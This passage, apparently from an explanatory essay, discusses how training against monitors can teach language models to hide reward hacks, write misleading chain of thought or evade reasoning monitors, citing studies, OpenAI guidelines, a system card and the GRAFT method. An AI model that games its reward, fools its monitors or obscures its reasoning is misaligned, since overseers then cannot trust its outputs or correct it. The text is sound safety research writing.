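|---|---|---|
| Honest programs | 900 | 900 |
| Overt hacks | 90 | 0 |
| Subtle hacks | 10 | 100 |
| Programs flagged | 99 | 9 |
| Hacks among unflagged programs | 1.1% | 10.1% |

The monitor now flags 91% fewer programs, although there are as many hacks as before. An unflagged program is now nine times as likely to contain a hack. A second monitor with different blind spots, kept out of training, could have revealed this.

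Real models can learn to exploit monitors. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite cases in which models trained against a language-model judge learned hacks too subtle for it to catch, or learned to impersonate it. They warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may therefore fail to detect hacks later.

The same concern applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an OpenAI post, explains that models may learn to write misleading reasoning if the reward depends on it. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that call for keeping the chain of thought out of training. According to The Indian Express's summary, automated graders should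 not be able to see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning.

That is a standard to aim for, and OpenAI has not always met it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* confirms that graders saw the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Limited accidental grading may therefore do little damage, but OpenAI still aims to avoid it.

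Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scales then in use. Pachocki and colleagues were less optimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026. They found that improvements in pretraining and some changes of architecture made models better at reasoning without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could make them better at controlling what they write. They call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect larger and more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, already describes it as better than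 GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

A developer can also train against a check without putting it in the reward. If she repeats a training run until the monitor finds nothing, she is selecting the model partly for passing the monitor. This pressure is much weaker than that of a reward, since choosing one run out of eight applies at most three bits of selection, while a reward can act on millions of attempts. But she should still keep some checks out of these decisions. This raises a practical objection to withholding checks from training, because a developer who finds a problem has to act on it. She can use the check to find the cause, such as a grader with a loophole, and repair that instead of penalising whatever the check flags.

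Hu and colleagues propose another way to use a monitor's verdicts, called GRAFT. It confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. The model therefore gains less from evading the monitor than it would under a penalty. In their experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

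Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training the reasoning directly, without a monitor. They reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models harder to monitor, and this method improved monitorability in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem.

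Rewarding explanations for being informative about a model's answer can also reward invented justifications, because a made-up justification for a wrong answer is highly informative about which answer the model will give. Such a justification would help a monitor predict the answer, but it could still mislead a person who wanted to know why the model chose it.
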